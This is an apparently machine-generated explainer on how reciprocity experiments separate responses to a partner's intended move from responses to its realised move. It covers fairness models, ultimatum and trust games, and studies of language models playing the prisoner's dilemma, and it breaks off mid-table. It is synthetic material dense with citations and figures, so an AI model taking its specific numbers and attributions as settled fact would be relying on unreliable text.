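# Intention-Based and Outcome-Based Reciprocity: Tests with Noisy or Constrained Partner Moves

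## What separates reciprocating from copying a partner's last move

Reciprocity is the habit of returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Economists and psychologists study it with simple games in which two players can help or hurt each other, and in the last few years researchers have run the same games with AI language models as players. A player can respond to the partner's *intended move*, which is the action the partner chose before any error or outside force changed it, or to the *realised move*, which is the action that took effect and determined the payoffs. If a partner tries to help but an error makes the action harmful, the intended move is kind and the realised move is unkind. *Intention-based reciprocity* responds to the intended move regardless of the outcome, while an *outcome-based response* depends only on the realised move or the payoffs it produced. The two moves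 are usually the same, and in those cases a player's behaviour doesn't show which one it is responding to.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

This work usually uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, in points, come from an experiment that Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) describe in *It's the thought that counts*. Each cell gives your own payoff first and your partner's second.

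| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

In this game, cooperating takes 2 points from you and gives your partner 3. Defecting changes neither score. Whatever your partner does, you finish 2 points better off by defecting (3 instead of 1 if your partner cooperates, 0 instead of −2 if your partner defects), but you each get 1 point if you both cooperate and nothing if you both defect. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Another common set of values is 5, 3, 1 and 0.

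In a single round, a player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate. Repeated rounds provide a reason, because each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Experimenters usually keep the last round uncertain, since a player who knows which round is last can defect in it without being punished later. Players who expect this then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Rand and colleagues gave every match a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, for an average of eight rounds.

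The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round and from then on repeats whatever the partner did in the round before. It had the highest score in a tournament of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, and it won Axelrod's second tournament too, against a field of 63 whose authors all had the results of the first. (Its standing has slipped since. In a close replication some twenty years later it came fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

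Tit-for-tat is a *last-move copier*, an agent that repeats its partner's previous realised move regardless of what caused it. A few lines of code can implement such an agent, without a variable for what the partner intended.

### Why ordinary play cannot tell them apart

Suppose a partner cooperates twice, defects once and then cooperates again, intending each move. A player who copies moves and one who responds to intent both start by cooperating (C), then respond to the previous round.

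| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's intended move | C | C | D | C | C |
| Partner's realised move | C | C | D | C | C |
| Last-move copier | C | C | C | D | C |
| Player who answers intent | C | C | C | D | C |

The bottom two rows match, and they would keep matching for as long as the partner's moves were deliberate, because both players receive the same input and apply the same rule to it. Suppose instead that the partner meant to cooperate in round 3 but defected by mistake. The copier still defects in round 4, while the player who responds to intentions cooperates. When Rand and colleagues estimated which strategies people had used in games without errors, they left out every strategy based on intentions, because intention and outcome are the same in those games.

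Studies of language models often use the word "reciprocity" for conduct that a copier would also show. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) defines it as an agent's cooperation rate after the partner cooperated minus its rate after the partner defected. A perfect copier scores 1, the maximum. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) sorts models by the same two rates and places Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, among the "strict reciprocators". The model cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% of the time after defection, a pattern the paper likens to tit-for-tat. These descriptions of conduct are fair, but the two rates involve no accidents, so they can't show whether the model would have overlooked one.

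### The two cells that carry the information

The partner's intended and realised moves can combine in four ways. The two kinds of agent behave differently only in the two cases, shown in bold, where those moves differ.

| | Realised: cooperate | Realised: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended: cooperate** | Deliberate cooperation. Both agents cooperate next. | **Accidental defection.** The copier defects; the intention-based player cooperates. |
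| **Intended: defect** | **Accidental cooperation.** The copier cooperates; the intention-based player defects. | Deliberate defection. Both agents defect next. |

Testing only accidental defection cannot identify an intention-based player, because other kinds of player also cooperate after it. An unconditional cooperator does, and so does a player using what Rand and colleagues call tolerant tit-for-tat, who defects only if the partner both meant to defect and did so. That player forgives the accident, but also cooperates after a partner tries to defect and fails. Rand and colleagues also describe a punitive pattern, in which a player counts a partner as cooperative only if intention and result were both good, and so treats both kinds of accident as defections. An intention-based player cooperates after accidental defection and defects after accidental cooperation.

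Even that pair of answers is not enough, because a contrarian agent that always does the opposite of the partner's realised move would give the same two answers. It can be identified only in the ordinary cases, where it defects against deliberate cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports a similar tendency in one model, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, which cooperated more after a partner's defection than after cooperation. A test should therefore include all four cells. The four cooperation rates show how far an agent's play shifts with intent (its *intention weight*) and how far with outcome (its *outcome weight*).

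### Three ways to break the link

The most direct method is to make some moves differ from what the partner chose. After the partner chooses, a computer flips the choice with a known probability, called the *execution noise* and written ε. Rand and colleagues set ε at 1/8. In their *explicit intentions* condition, players saw both the partner's intended move and the realised one. Without that information, players have to infer the intention from the pattern of moves, and those who copy can keep retaliating against each other long after a single error. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, used dice instead. One player divided $10 by choosing which of three dice to roll. The first was likely to give a selfish split, the second a fair one and the third a generous one. The choice of die revealed the intention, but any die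 could produce any split. The way chance is described also matters. In a follow-up with 96 people recruited online, Rand and colleagues explained the same bad result to some as an error and to others as a lottery. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated its intentionality 2.27 when it was described as an error and 3.33 when it was described as a lottery.

A second method takes the decision away from the partner. In a *random-device control*, a computer, die or lottery makes the move, and the experimenter compares responses to it with responses to the same move from a person. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, had an experimenter roll two ten-sided dice in front of each responding player, so that nobody could doubt where the move came from. They gave the dice the same odds as the choices of real people in an earlier experiment, because a responder might otherwise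 resent an unfair device. The partner has no intended move, so this design has no mismatched cell. If responses to the device are weaker, something other than the payoffs must have affected the responses to people, but it need not be intent. Cushman and colleagues point out that a partner replaced by a die also loses control over the result, and people may hold others to account for whatever they partly control.

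The remaining method still lets the partner choose, but only from a restricted set of options (in the extreme, a set of one). Such a choice is called a *constrained move*. Falk and colleagues give two conditions for a move to signal good or bad will: the mover could have chosen something clearly kinder or clearly less kind, and the mover had full control over the choice. Restricting the options violates the first condition, whereas deciding the move by dice violates the second. The classic demonstration uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that people rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A rule based only on the offer would produce the same rejection rate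 every time.

### How a language model plays

A large language model is a program, trained on a vast body of human writing, that produces text in response to text. It becomes an *agent* when a second program sends it a description of a situation, treats its reply as an action, and sends back the consequences. To play a prisoner's dilemma this way, the model needs only a *prompt* containing the rules and the history of play, and an agreed format for its answer.

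Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) print a complete prompt of this kind in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. The prompt labels the two options L and R instead of "cooperate" and "defect", lists the points for each combination, gives both players' choices and earnings from the previous round, and includes an instruction to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Because the researchers wrote the previous round into the prompt, they could test every possible one, and they ran each 50 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, except after it had cooperated and the partner had defected, when it always defected. OpenAI's GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. Neither model exactly copied its partner's last move. After mutual defection, a copier would defect again, but Claude cooperated. After a round in which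 it alone had defected, a copier would cooperate, but GPT-4o defected. Both departures from copying depend on the model's own last move and have nothing to do with the partner's intentions, which the prompt gave no way to vary.

The wording of a prompt can unintentionally make an accidental move look deliberate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a model reason step by step and finish with a line beginning "ACTION:". Their program then flipped the action 10% of the time. The prompt warned that a player can occasionally take an unintended action, but its history listed the realised moves and introduced each with the verb "chose", so the partner saw flipped and deliberate moves described in the same words. The partner could suspect an accident but had no direct way to identify one.

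### What a response to intent can rest on

An agent that overlooks an accidental defection but punishes a deliberate one might do so out of a taste for fairness, a willingness to give up points to reward good will or punish ill will. The clearest test is a game played once, because the player cannot gain in a later round from rewarding or punishing. As Rand and colleagues note, a player who wanted only money would ignore intentions in such a game, but many people take them into account. The researchers suggest that this may be a rule of thumb carried over from repeated dealings, where it was profitable. Formal theories of fairness disagree over whether such a taste concerns intentions at all or only the division of the money.

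In a repeated game, a perfectly selfish player also has reason to care about intent, because it helps predict the partner's next move. Martin and Cushman (2015) separated prediction from punishment in *To Punish or to Leave*. One player divided $4 by rolling either a die that favoured a selfish split or one that favoured an even split. Some responders could then add to or subtract from that player's earnings, while others could choose whether to stay with the same player for another round. Of the 31 who chose whether to stay, 24 responded to the choice of die and only 8 to the result of the roll. Of the 31 who could reward or punish, 14 responded to the choice and 14 to the result. Cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma combines the two decisions, since it rewards the partner for the last round and is also a bet on the next, so the motive can't be identified from the move alone.

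A language model may also be following a learned norm of speech. In human writing, people who hear that something was an accident tend to reply that no harm was done, and a model trained on that writing can reproduce the reply without caring about fairness or predicting what its partner will do. Familiar text can also affect how a model plays. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being told its name. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, so that mutual defection brought one year each in prison and mutual cooperation three, it defected in 70% of opening rounds if it answered directly but in only 35% if it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have led it back to the textbook advice to cooperate.

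Polite words may also have no effect on the next move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed both agents the messages and then asked for their next moves. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after rounds in which it was the injured party, and then defected even when its opponent cooperated. A message such as "no hard feelings" after an accident is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will move next.

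## How theories of fairness score the intent behind a move

A small ultimatum game shows how the formal theories of fairness differ over intent. A proposer with 10 points to divide offers 8/2, keeping 8 and giving the responder 2. In each version of the game, the proposer has only one alternative, which is 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or 8/2 again (so no choice at all). Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used these four versions in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. A responder who wanted only points would accept 8/2 in every version, since rejecting it earns nothing.

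### Models that look only at the division

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known outcome model in 1999. Its idea is *inequity aversion*: people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are behind. If player i receives xᵢ and the other player receives xⱼ, player i tries to maximise

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

α is the player's dislike of being behind, and β, which is never larger than α, is the dislike of being ahead. Accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and rejecting it is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3. The formula does not include the proposer's alternative, so a responder who rejects 8/2 in one version must reject it in all four.

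Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar model in 2000 that uses a player's share of the total instead of the gap between players. In a simple two-player form, utility is a·x − (b/2)(s − ½)², where s is the share. Accepting is worth 2a − 0.045b. Rejecting is worth 0 because the model treats two players with nothing as having equal shares. The responder therefore rejects if b is more than about 44 times a, and the alternative again makes no difference.

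One experiment counts against the idea that people punish only to reduce inequality. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, cite a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which players could afterwards pay to punish each other. The experimenters set the price so that punishing a defector did not narrow the payoff gap between defector and punisher. An inequity-averse player has no reason to pay that price, but 46.8% of cooperators did.

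Outcome models can still explain some results that look like responses to intent. Sebald (2007), in *Procedural Concerns and Reciprocity*, describes a variant in which people also care about the payoff difference they expected before a lottery was drawn. They would resent a bad result less if the lottery had been fair. The variant can explain, without reference to intent, why responders reject random offers less often than human ones. However, it applies only to single decisions, not to longer games.

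### Kindness measured from a midpoint

Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people return kindness for kindness, and that the kindness of a choice depends on beliefs as well as on what else the player could have done. A rejected offer gives the responder nothing, so to judge the proposer's intention we need to know what reply the proposer expected.

Rabin's reference point is halfway between the most and the least that a player could have given the other. The kindness of a choice is its distance from that midpoint, divided by the whole range of possible payoffs. But Rabin's theory leaves out the order of moves. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998), in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, which a journal published in 2004, show the trouble this causes in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. Rabin's theory allows an equilibrium (a set of choices and beliefs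 that fit together) in which the second player would cooperate even after a defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger have players revise their beliefs after each move, so a defection changes the opinion of the defector. They also drop the division by the range:

Kindness of an offer = what the responder is expected to get − ½ (the most + the least the proposer could have given)

Responder's utility = own payoff + Y × (kindness of the offer) × (kindness of the reply)

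Y is the responder's concern for reciprocity. The responder gains from answering unkindness with unkindness, because the product in the second line is positive when both factors are negative. The "most" and "least" cover only efficient strategies, which leaves out choices needlessly bad for everyone. Otherwise, the mere possibility of taking 1,000 points from the responder would make any ordinary offer look generous.

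If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the kindness of 8/2 in the four versions is:

- Against 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5, so the kindness is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5.
- Against 2/8, the midpoint is 5, so the kindness is 2 − 5 = −3.
- With no alternative, the midpoint is 2, so the kindness is 0.
- Against 10/0, the midpoint is 1, so the kindness is +1.

Accepting is the responder's only efficient strategy, so it has a kindness of 0. Rejecting costs the proposer 8, so it has a kindness of −8. When the proposer's alternative was 5/5, rejecting is worth Y × (−1.5) × (−8) = 12Y and accepting is worth 2, so the responder rejects if Y is above 1/6. When the alternative was 2/8, the threshold falls to 1/12. In the other two versions, no value of Y leads to rejection, because the offer was not unkind.

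Rabin divides by the range of possible payoffs, which changes the ranking. An 8/2 offer scores −½ against both 5/5 and 2/8, because in each case it is the worse available offer for the responder. It scores 0 when the alternative is also 8/2, and +½ when 8/2 is the better offer.

These numbers depend on what the proposer expects the responder to do. Suppose instead that the proposer expects the responder to reject 8/2 and accept 5/5. Offering 8/2 then gives the responder 0 when 5 was possible, so the offer's kindness is −2.5, and the responder rejects it if Y is above 1/10. When Y is between 1/10 and 1/6, either response can fulfil the expectation that led to it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find the same self-fulfilling expectations in the full ultimatum game, where some intermediate offers can be either accepted or rejected in equilibrium.

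### The intention factor

Falk and Fischbacher began by asking 111 students in Zurich to rate divisions of 10 Swiss francs from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind), varying what else the person dividing the money could have chosen. An 8/2 split averaged −71.9 when any whole-franc division was possible, −47.7 when the only alternative was 2/8, and −31.5 when there was no alternative. The division alone can't explain these ratings, because the same split scored differently depending on the alternatives, and intent alone can't explain them, because a forced split still scored below 0.

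Their model therefore multiplies an outcome by an intention:

Kindness = intention factor × (responder's payoff − proposer's payoff)

For an 8/2 offer, the outcome is always 2 − 8 = −6. The intention factor lies between 0 and 1. When an offer gives the responder less than the proposer, the factor works as follows.

- It is 1 if the proposer could have given the responder more without falling behind the responder.
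- It is k if the proposer could not have given the responder more. Here k is a personal constant for how much the responder minds an unequal outcome that nobody intended. (Falk and Fischbacher write it as ε, the usual symbol for execution noise.)
- If every better offer would have put the proposer behind, the factor is 1 minus the proposer's shortfall under the alternative divided by the responder's shortfall under the actual offer, but never less than k.

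When the partner had several alternatives, the factor is the highest value that any of them gives. A responder with k = 1 cares only about outcomes, while one with k = 0 ignores unintended outcomes.

When the alternative is 5/5, the factor is 1. When it is 2/8, the formula gives 1 − 6/6 = 0, which the lower limit raises to k. The factor is this low because it would be unreasonable to expect proposers to take the smaller share of an unequal split. The factor is also k in the remaining two versions. The table compares the models.

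| Proposer's only alternative | Inequity aversion: value of accepting | Midpoint kindness | Intention factor | Kindness with intention factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 2 − 6α | −1.5 | 1 | −6 |
| 2/8 | 2 − 6α | −3 | k | −6k |
| 8/2 | 2 − 6α | 0 | k | −6k |
| 10/0 | 2 − 6α | +1 | k | −6k |

Falk and Fischbacher turn kindness into a probability of acceptance. If ρ is the responder's concern for reciprocity and the total is scaled to 1, the responder accepts 8/2 with probability 5/(12ρ) when the alternative is 5/5 and 5/(12kρ) in the other versions, both capped at 1. The paper prints these two expressions the wrong way round, contrary to its definition of the factor. With ρ = 2 and k = 0.2, the responder accepts 21% of the time when the alternative is 5/5 and always accepts in the other three versions.

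### Where the two approaches disagree

The models disagree most when the alternative is 2/8. The midpoint model rates 8/2 as most unkind there, because the responder could have had 8 points, while Falk and Fischbacher's model, with its intention factor, rates it no worse than a forced offer. The midpoint model compares the responder's payoff with what the responder might have had, whereas the outcome term in Falk and Fischbacher's model compares it with the proposer's payoff. This difference also explains the bottom row, where the midpoint model counts an offer of 2 as kind because the alternative was 0, but Falk and Fischbacher's model counts it as mildly unkind because the proposer keeps 8.

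Neither ranking fully matches the rejections that Falk and colleagues observed, which were most common when the alternative was 5/5, followed by 2/8, 8/2 and 10/0. The intention factor correctly puts 5/5 first but ties the other three, while the midpoint model puts 2/8 first. The Zurich students also distinguished between cases that the intention factor treats alike. They rated 8/2 at −9.1 when every alternative was worse for the recipient, much less negative than the −31.5 they gave a forced split.

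*Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested both approaches with twelve mini-ultimatum games. The online experiment recruited 496 students at the University of Hamburg, 427 of them as responders. Each responder decided in advance whether to accept or reject every possible offer in every game, and the experimenters paid one pair in ten for a randomly chosen game. All twelve games included an 8/2 offer, so only the alternatives varied.

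| Game | Alternatives to 8/2 | Midpoint kindness | Intention factor | Rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | k | 35% |
| 2 | 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 9/1 | +0.5 | k | 32% |
| 4 | 7/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 4/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 54% |
| 6 | 3/7 | −2.5 | 1/3 or k, if higher | 48% |
| 7 | 3/4 | −1 | 5/6 or k, if higher | 49% |
| 8 | 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | −0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | −1 | 1 | 61% |
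| 10 | 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 11 | 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| 12 | 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | −0.5 | 1 | 59% |

Inequity aversion predicts the same rejection rate for all twelve games, but the observed rates range from 32% to 62%. The midpoint model also does poorly. It predicts the most rejections in game 6 and none in game 3, where 137 people rejected an offer that was better for them than the alternative.

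The intention factor works better in the games with a single alternative. Rejections were common when the proposer could easily have been fairer (games 2, 4 and 5) and less common when the proposer could not (games 1 and 3). However, the factor does not explain why games 6 and 7 had the same result. It fails in the games with four options because it predicts equal rejection in games 8 to 12, but three of those games had rates near 60% and two had rates near 50%.

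Hinz and Nicklisch noticed that in the two games with lower rates, 8/2 was the second-best of the four offers for the responder. In the other three games, it was third or last. They suggest judging intent against the median offer, so that one generous alternative does not make every other choice look deliberately mean. This fits the results, but because the suggestion came after them, it needs to be tested on new games.

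The result against the midpoint model also depends on assuming that proposers expect acceptance. A responder in game 3 can treat 8/2 as unkind if they think the proposer expected 8/2 to be rejected and 9/1 to be accepted, although that would be a strange combination of expectations. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2010), in *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games*, asked players for their beliefs instead of assuming them. In both a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game, second movers behaved largely as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory predicts.

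Both approaches have another weakness because they multiply the partner's unkindness by the damage done in return. If extra punishment is free, the harshest possible punishment maximises this product, even for a slight offence. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, tested this in a game where a responder who rejected an offer kept a fixed fraction of it and could then set the proposer's payoff at no further cost. The standard reciprocity models accounted for between 18% and 38% of responders, depending on the fraction kept. Many others punished less harshly when the proposer had offered more.

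### Moves as evidence of character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, explains responses to intent without any measure of kindness. Players in this model care about what sort of person they are dealing with. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ + [(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)] · xⱼ

where aᵢ is i's own altruism, between −1 (spiteful) and 1 (generous), and λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the other player's altruism. Nobody knows a partner's altruism for certain, but a move can reveal something about it. With λ = 0 the model fails to fit ultimatum data. The amount of spite needed to explain the rejections would lead proposers to demand more than they do.

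Hinz and Nicklisch point out that if a proposer expects acceptance, the responder learns almost nothing from a choice of 8/2 over 5/5. Anyone who values their own points above the responder's would choose 8/2, and the model assumes that everyone has this preference. The choice is more informative when there is a risk of rejection. Suppose the proposer expects responders to reject 8/2 one time in five and never to reject the alternative. The proposer then prefers 8/2 to 5/5 only if they value a point for the responder at less than about 0.41 of their own. When the alternative is 2/8, the limit is about 0.69. The same offer therefore reflects worse on the proposer's character when 5/5 was available, which is consistent with the higher rejection rate in that case. When the proposer has no alternative, the responder learns nothing from the offer and has to rely on what people are like on average,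 though a spiteful responder may still reject it.

### Accidents and forced moves

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger limit their theory to games without moves by chance, so it does not directly cover accidents. Sebald (2010), in *Attribution and reciprocity*, presents an extension of it as a general framework for games in which payoffs depend partly on chance. In his example, someone has one concert ticket and two friends who want it. Giving the ticket to one friend is unkind to the other, but flipping a coin is unkind to neither because the ticket holder chose only the odds. The more the odds favour one result, the more responsible the ticket holder is for it.

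The same principle applies to execution noise. In the prisoner's dilemma of Rand and colleagues, cooperating gives the partner 3 points, and a computer flips one move in eight. Counting only the points from the move itself, a player who intends to cooperate gives 7/8 × 3 = 2.625 points on average, and one who intends to defect gives 0.375. The midpoint is 1.5, so the kindness of the two choices is +1.125 and −1.125, whichever move the computer carries out. Without noise, the values would be +1.5 and −1.5. If the computer flipped half of all moves (ε = 1/2), both would be 0, because the player's choice would no longer affect the odds of cooperation.

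Falk and Fischbacher handle random offers by setting the intention factor to k, which reduces the response to a bad outcome without removing it. Applied to accidents, the factor can shrink the response but not reverse it, so, oddly, a partner who tries to defect but cooperates by mistake still receives a little gratitude. Gago (2020), in *Reciprocity and Uncertainty*, found that unkind intentions were enough to provoke punishment whatever the outcome, which the factor cannot explain when used this way.

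The next table gives each model's judgement when a player knows what the partner intended.

| Model | Accidental defection | Accidental cooperation | Forced defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Same as deliberate defection | Same as deliberate cooperation | Same as deliberate defection |
| Midpoint, judged on the odds chosen | Kind | Unkind | Neither kind nor unkind |
| Intention factor set to k | Mildly unkind | Mildly kind | Mildly unkind |
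| Levine's types | Sign of a more generous partner | Sign of a less generous partner | No information |

A player who judges a move neither kind nor unkind has only self-interest to act on, and so accepts in the ultimatum game but defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player who fully excuses a forced defection may therefore still defect, as would a player who copies the partner's last move. Forced cooperation distinguishes these two players better in a single round. The midpoint model predicts defection, because the partner deserves no credit for the only move available, while a copier cooperates.

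### Why none of the models describes a last-move copier

In ordinary play, the theories and the copier often agree. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover always defects after a defection in both Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory and Falk and Fischbacher's, as the copier does. After cooperation, the copier always cooperates, but in the theories the reply depends on how much the second mover cares about reciprocity. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call this Y, and with the payoffs they use, the second mover cooperates for certain if Y is above 1, never if Y is below 0.5, and with probability (2Y − 1)/Y in between.

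Inequity aversion comes closest to copying because it ignores whether a move was intended. If the players in Rand and colleagues' game moved one after the other, an inequity-averse second mover would defect after any realised defection. After any realised cooperation, cooperating would give each player 1 point, while defecting would give the second mover 3 and the first mover −2, so a second mover with β above 0.4 would cooperate. That player would make the same move as the copier in all four combinations of intended and realised moves.

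Changing the payoffs distinguishes a copier from a player who cares only about the division of points. If cooperating meant giving up 1 point instead of 2, the threshold for β would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. A player with β = 0.3 would then return cooperation in the new game but not in the original, whereas a copier would return it in both. The two players have the same intention weight, zero, so that weight alone cannot identify a copier.

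## Partners with few alternatives or no choice

When experimenters keep a partner's move the same but change the partner's other options, or let a coin or dice decide the move, people usually respond differently. Part of the response tends to remain even when nobody chose the move.

### Rejections in the four mini-ultimatum games

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk and colleagues found that responders rejected the 8/2 offer 44.4% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and 8.9% of the time when the only alternative was 10/0. Nicklisch and Wolff report that 18% still rejected it when the proposer had no alternative. The table compares these rates with the predictions, which assume that proposers expect responders to accept.

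| Proposer's only alternative | Observed rejections of 8/2 | Inequity aversion | Midpoint kindness | Intention factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% | Same in all four games | Some | Most |
| 2/8 | Between 18% and 44.4% | Same in all four games | Most | Fewer |
| 8/2 (no choice) | 18% | Same in all four games | None | Same as for 2/8 |
| 10/0 | 8.9% | Same in all four games | None | Same as for 2/8 |

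Inequity aversion explains these results worst, because it would require 44% of people to have an α above 1/3 in the first game but no more than 9% in the last.

Midpoint kindness explains why rejections fall when the proposer cannot offer 5/5. But it predicts no rejections in the bottom two games, where 18% and 9% of responders gave up their 2 points.

The intention factor comes closer to the observed rejection rates. If all responders have the same concern for reciprocity (ρ = 0.75) and the same weight on unintended outcomes (k = 0.68), the model predicts 44% rejections against 5/5 and 18% in the game with no choice, as observed. But it also predicts 18% in the remaining two games, which is too high for 10/0 and too low for 2/8. Allowing responders to differ would not help, because the model gives each person the same chance of rejecting in these three games. The error at 10/0 may be partly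 due to chance. In the later Hamburg experiment with twelve games, responders rejected 8/2 almost as often when the alternative was worse for them (32%) as when there was none (35%).

Levine's model, which treats a move as evidence of the partner's character, can produce the whole order of rejection rates. An 8/2 offer can reflect worse on a proposer who could have offered 5/5 than on one who could have offered 2/8, and a forced offer gives no evidence about the proposer. Choosing 8/2 over 10/0 can even reflect well on the proposer. If proposers expect responders to reject 8/2 20% of the time and 10/0 30% of the time, those who choose 8/2 must value a point for the responder at more than 0.375 of a point for themselves. The model's success is weaker support than it seems, because it depends on assumed expectations, and different expectations would change the 0.375 threshold.

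In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues concluded that models fit the data if they include both intentions and the division of money, but not if they include only one.

In *Reference Points and Negative Reciprocity in Simple Sequential Games*, Brandts and Sola tested whether the second player's reaction to a fixed benchmark outcome changed when they varied the payoffs of an outcome that player could no longer reach. In *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Falk and colleagues describe the result as similar to their own, in that the available choices affected how fair people thought the outcome was.

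Brandts and Sola call the unattainable outcome a "reference point", which suggests another explanation for all these results. Seeing 5/5 among the options might lead responders to think of 5 as the normal amount, so that 2 feels like a loss. They would then reject 8/2 more often without considering what the proposer wanted. Changing the alternatives can't rule this out, but having a coin or dice choose between the same alternatives can, because the responder still sees what might have happened even though the proposer didn't make the choice.

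### Trust that a partner chose or had imposed on them

Rejecting an offer is a punishment, while trust games measure the reward side of reciprocity. In the trust game in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* (Cox and Deck, 2006), the first player can either end the game with $10 for each player or trust the second player with $40. The second player then either cooperates, keeping $25 and returning $15, or defects and keeps all $40.

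Cox and Deck found that 21 of 33 second players cooperated (64%) when the first player had chosen to trust them. When the other player had no move and the second player picked one of the same two divisions, only 8 of 24 picked the cooperative one (33%). In another version, a coin toss decided whether the game ended at $10 each or went on to the second player, and the first players left the room before the toss. Of the 20 second players who got to decide, 7 cooperated (35%). The coin version is the more informative comparison because second players could still see the $10 alternative, so its absence can't explain why cooperation fell.

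The gap is about 30 percentage points when the coin version and the version without a first player are taken together. The samples are small, so a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 8 to 51 points. The coin sessions also took place later, with newly recruited students, so students were not randomly assigned to versions.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, used a simpler control, in which the rules required the first player to pass the decision to the second player. Outcome models predict equal cooperation after compulsory and voluntary trust. In the voluntary game, 17 of 27 first players chose to trust. Cox and Deck describe the second players' behaviour as essentially the same as in their own games, with about a third cooperating when trust was compulsory.

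Even a free choice can reveal little about a partner's intentions. Cox and Deck discuss an experiment by Bohnet, Frey and Huck in which the first player could enter a contract and the second could honour or break it. A breach led, with some probability, to enforcement and a penalty. Second players honoured the contract 75% of the time when that probability was low, 30% when it was intermediate and 86% when it was high. According to Cox and Deck, a selfish first player would have entered the contract anyway at the intermediate level, so entering it was no longer a sign of trust. At the high level, second players had a selfish reason to honour it. But participants played repeatedly, so experience with earlier partners may also have contributed.

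### Dice in the partner's place

Blount (1995) was an early experiment that used a random device as a control. Responders in an ultimatum game faced offers from an interested party, a disinterested party or chance, and their willingness to reject an offer depended on its source. Offerman (2002) also used a random device and found that intent affected responses to harmful moves but had little or no effect on responses to helpful ones.

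Falk and colleagues accept the direction of these results on harmful moves but criticise the methods. In Blount's condition with human offers, participants made decisions as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count. Participants facing a random device decided only as responders. People who have just made an offer may judge offers differently, so the two groups differed in more than the source of the offer. In one of Blount's conditions, the experimenters wrote the offers while participants believed that other people had made them, and some participants may have noticed. Falk and colleagues also object that Offerman's random device did not have the same odds as human choices. Bolton and colleagues later showed that changing the odds changes how fair people think a random procedure is.

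*Testing Theories of Fairness* used a game designed to avoid these problems. Both players start with 12 points, each worth one Swiss franc. The first player can take as many as 6 points from the second or give as many as 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. The second player can then reward the first by handing over points, or punish the first by paying 1 point for every 3 points removed. The first player chose the move in 33 pairs, and the experimenter's dice roll determined it in the other 23. All 112 participants were students in Zurich who played once and knew their role from the start.

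Second players had to state a response to each of the 13 possible moves before learning which one had occurred. Both groups saw the same table of odds, so they had the same reason to expect a good or bad move.

The next table gives the change that second players made to the first player's points, for five of the 13 moves.

| First player's move | Average, person chose | Average, dice chose | Median, person chose | Median, dice chose |
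|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 | −9 | 0 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 | −6 | 0 |
| Neither gives nor takes | −0.88 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
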